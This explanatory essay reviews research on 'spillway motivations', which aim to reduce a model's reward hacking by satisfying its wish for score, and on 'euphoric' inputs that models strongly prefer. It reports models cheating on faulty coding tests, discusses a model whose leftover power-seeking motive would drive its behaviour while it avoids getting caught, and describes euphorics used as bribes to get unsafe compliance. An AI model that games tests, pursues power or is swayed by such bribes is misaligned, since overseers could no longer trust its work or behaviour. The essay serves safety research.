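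### The first experiment

*Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* reports a first experiment. It used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and coding problems that each had one faulty test, so a correct program always failed. The model could see the tests, which let it cheat by writing a program that just returned the expected answers.

First, they trained the model on made-up documents about PRISM-4, a fictional AI that mildly wants a score of 1. They then trained it on examples from 200 other problems, in which PRISM-4 reasons that its wish is unsatisfied and decides to cheat. Next, they ran reinforcement learning on 93 of the faulty problems, telling the model in the prompt that its wish was unsatisfied. Finally, they told it that its wish was satisfied and tested it on 10 new problems.

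| Training method | Rate of cheating in the final test |
|---|---|
| Spillway, with the cheating examples | About 10% |
| Spillway, without the examples | About 100% |
| Best general instruction to cheat | About 50% |
| Instruction to cheat in a specific way | About 0% |

The last two rows show inoculation prompting, in which developers ask a model to cheat during training so that it is less likely to cheat when nobody has asked. The comparison favours the spillway method because the inoculation-prompted models had no extra training before reinforcement learning. Telling a model how to cheat worked best, but developers can do that only if they know the trick in advance. The spillway examples had the same limitation, since they showed the kind of cheating the model would later use.

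The low rate of cheating doesn't show that the model had acquired a wish that the promise satisfied. When its prompt described the wish as unsatisfied, the model cheated even on simple problems with correct tests, where an honest solution would have earned full marks. A model that cared about both score and honesty would have solved them honestly. The researchers attribute this cheating to their examples, which never showed an unsatisfied model solving a problem honestly.

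The model may simply have learned to cheat under one prompt and not the other. Commenters suggested checking this by training and testing with two unrelated prompts, or with prompts that differ by only a few words. If cheating fell just as much with prompts that didn't mention a wish, satisfaction probably wouldn't be the explanation.

### Objections

Even a model with the intended wish might keep automatic habits. For example, it might always end a program early with a command that reports success, without first considering its score. Promising it full marks wouldn't stop that. The Redwood researchers reply that such habits are easier to spot and train away, and that a strong wish for score should make training less likely to create them. Their first claim is plausible for a crude trick in code, but less so for a habit of writing research that sounds more careful than it is.

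A satisfied model might also stop trying. Mallen reports that people who read drafts of the proposal disagreed about this more than any other point. Some couldn't see why effort would fall, while others thought this problem would almost certainly make the proposal fail. A model may keep going after its code has failed ten times because it wants reward. The spillway experiment couldn't measure whether satisfaction reduces effort, because every training problem was faulty and the training taught no useful skill.

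Mallen argues that if satisfaction makes a model lazy, the model was probably less dangerous to begin with. A single-minded reward-seeker would still work hard for the small bonus, so a model that slacks off probably doesn't pursue reward consistently enough to seize power for it. This somewhat eases the worry about a takeover, but Mallen mainly hopes to get careful safety research out of these models, and a lazy model wouldn't provide it.

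Developers could train the satisfied model to work harder, but Mallen warns that this might cause "hedonic adaptation", after which easily provided rewards no longer satisfy it. The model would then resemble the agents that Dubey and colleagues simulated, whose standard for a good reward rose with experience. Mallen suggests measuring again after training how much reward the model needs, which would help only if some easily provided reward still satisfied it.

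The model might also not believe the promise. If it thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance that developers will give the promised reward, a reward worth 0.99 is worth about 0.59 to it, and cheating becomes the better option once its chance of success is above 59 per cent. Mallen suggests that developers should keep their promises even in experiments, and donated the money from the trial with Claude. Under the spillway proposal, developers would also train models to believe what they are told about scores. OpenAI notes that models can be suspicious of claims in their prompts, so promising full marks in the prompt may not be enough.

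A more serious problem is that satisfying one wish could leave a worse one as the model's main motive. Suppose 90 per cent of a model's motivation is a wish for a high score and 10 per cent is a wish for power. Once its score is assured, the wish for power determines most of its behaviour, although the wish for a high score still gives it a reason to avoid getting caught. Mallen accepts that this could be a decisive reason not to satisfy some models. Developers would need to be fairly confident that a model has no ambitious hidden aims, which is much harder than finding one easily satisfied wish.

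The spillway design could make it even harder for developers to tell whether a model has good motives, because a model that only wants a high score will also behave well in training whenever good behaviour scores well. The researchers hope good motives will survive alongside the wish for a high score, but they haven't yet shown this.

### If a larger reward appears

Mallen's procedure sets the payment by comparing it with things that developers can cheaply offer, so those things define its tuning range. If someone later offers the model a reward it values far more, the payment is still worth 0.99, but breaking the rules becomes worthwhile at a much smaller chance of success.

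| Value of the new reward | Chance of success needed to make breaking the rules worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 2 | 49.5% |
| 10 | 9.9% |
| 1,000 | About 0.1% |

The spillway design is meant to prevent this by capping the model's wish for reward. The made-up documents described PRISM-4 as considering a score of 1.5 no better than 1. If a model had such a wish, an offer of 1,000 points wouldn't tempt it. But the researchers report no test in which they offered the satisfied model a higher score for cheating, so they haven't shown that the cap works.

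The researchers also want the model to ignore scores offered by anyone but its developers. OpenAI describes a partly trained model that was asked for a random odd number but answered 4, because what looked like stray data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. A spillway model would have to believe a developer's promise of full marks and disregard a similar promise from someone else, even though both arrive as text.

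A cap on the score also wouldn't limit the appeal of a different kind of reward, just as someone who has eaten enough stew may still want pudding.

### Inputs that models strongly prefer

Richard Ren and colleagues have created rewards that some models prefer to almost anything else. For the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), they repeatedly asked models which of two options they preferred and used the answers to design inputs that the models would choose over other options. They call these inputs euphorics. One, written for Qwen 2.5 72B, describes warm sunlight, fresh bread and laughing friends. In some contrived tests, models chose a text like this over saving a human life.

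The image versions look like coloured static to people, but models describe them as kittens, baby pandas or smiling families. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a guide to the paper, explains that the researchers started with noise and adjusted the pixels over 500 steps. For one model, the image overtook the best natural picture after about 75 steps, and its score later levelled off. Ponce and colleagues used a similar method to evolve pictures that excited a monkey's neurons, but here the model's stated choices guided the search.

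Models ranked these images above at least 97 per cent of 644 written descriptions, including one of a cure for cancer. The comparison is odd because the models saw the images but only read about the cure.

In another experiment, a model had four unlabelled options, which led to euphoric images, good natural images, poor natural images or images designed to be unpleasant. It had to try each option once and could then choose freely. Over 100 rounds, three models picked the euphoric option 61, 78 and 82 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. The models chose the euphoric images more often than good natural ones, so the euphoric images fit the definition of a supernormal stimulus fairly well.

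The Center for AI Safety calls this "addiction-like behavior", but repeated choice is weak evidence of addiction. The model had no task to neglect, and choosing the best of four options every time is sensible. The overall percentages also don't show whether the images lost their appeal over successive rounds. A model that can see its earlier choices might partly be copying them, as may have happened in the number-balancing games. Researchers could check this by removing the euphoric option and seeing whether the model chooses good natural pictures just as consistently.

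A little evidence about stopping comes from *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026), in which Ren says that a euphoric image makes a model less likely to end a conversation when it has the option. But models mostly use that option to leave unpleasant conversations, so the image may make a conversation more tolerable rather than override a sense of having had enough.

The images also changed measures that the researchers hadn't optimised them for. Models' average rating of their own happiness rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, their writing became more positive, and they did about as well as before on standard tests of ability. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, argues that results like these don't distinguish anything like pleasure from a preference, a judgement of value or role-play. The satiation proposal depends mainly on whether such a preference changes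 what a model does, which it could do whether or not the model feels pleasure.

Ren and colleagues tested this by offering models euphoric images in return for complying with unsafe requests. The models complied more often than when offered neutral images, but usually by less than 10 percentage points, and in most cases by less than 5. Safety training seems to have mostly held, even though the models strongly preferred the euphoric images. But these models had no spillway training, and nobody had first promised them a full score, so the result doesn't show whether a satisfied model would be harder to tempt.

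An image made for one model also had little or no effect on others, so anyone hoping to bribe a model would probably have to design the reward for that model.
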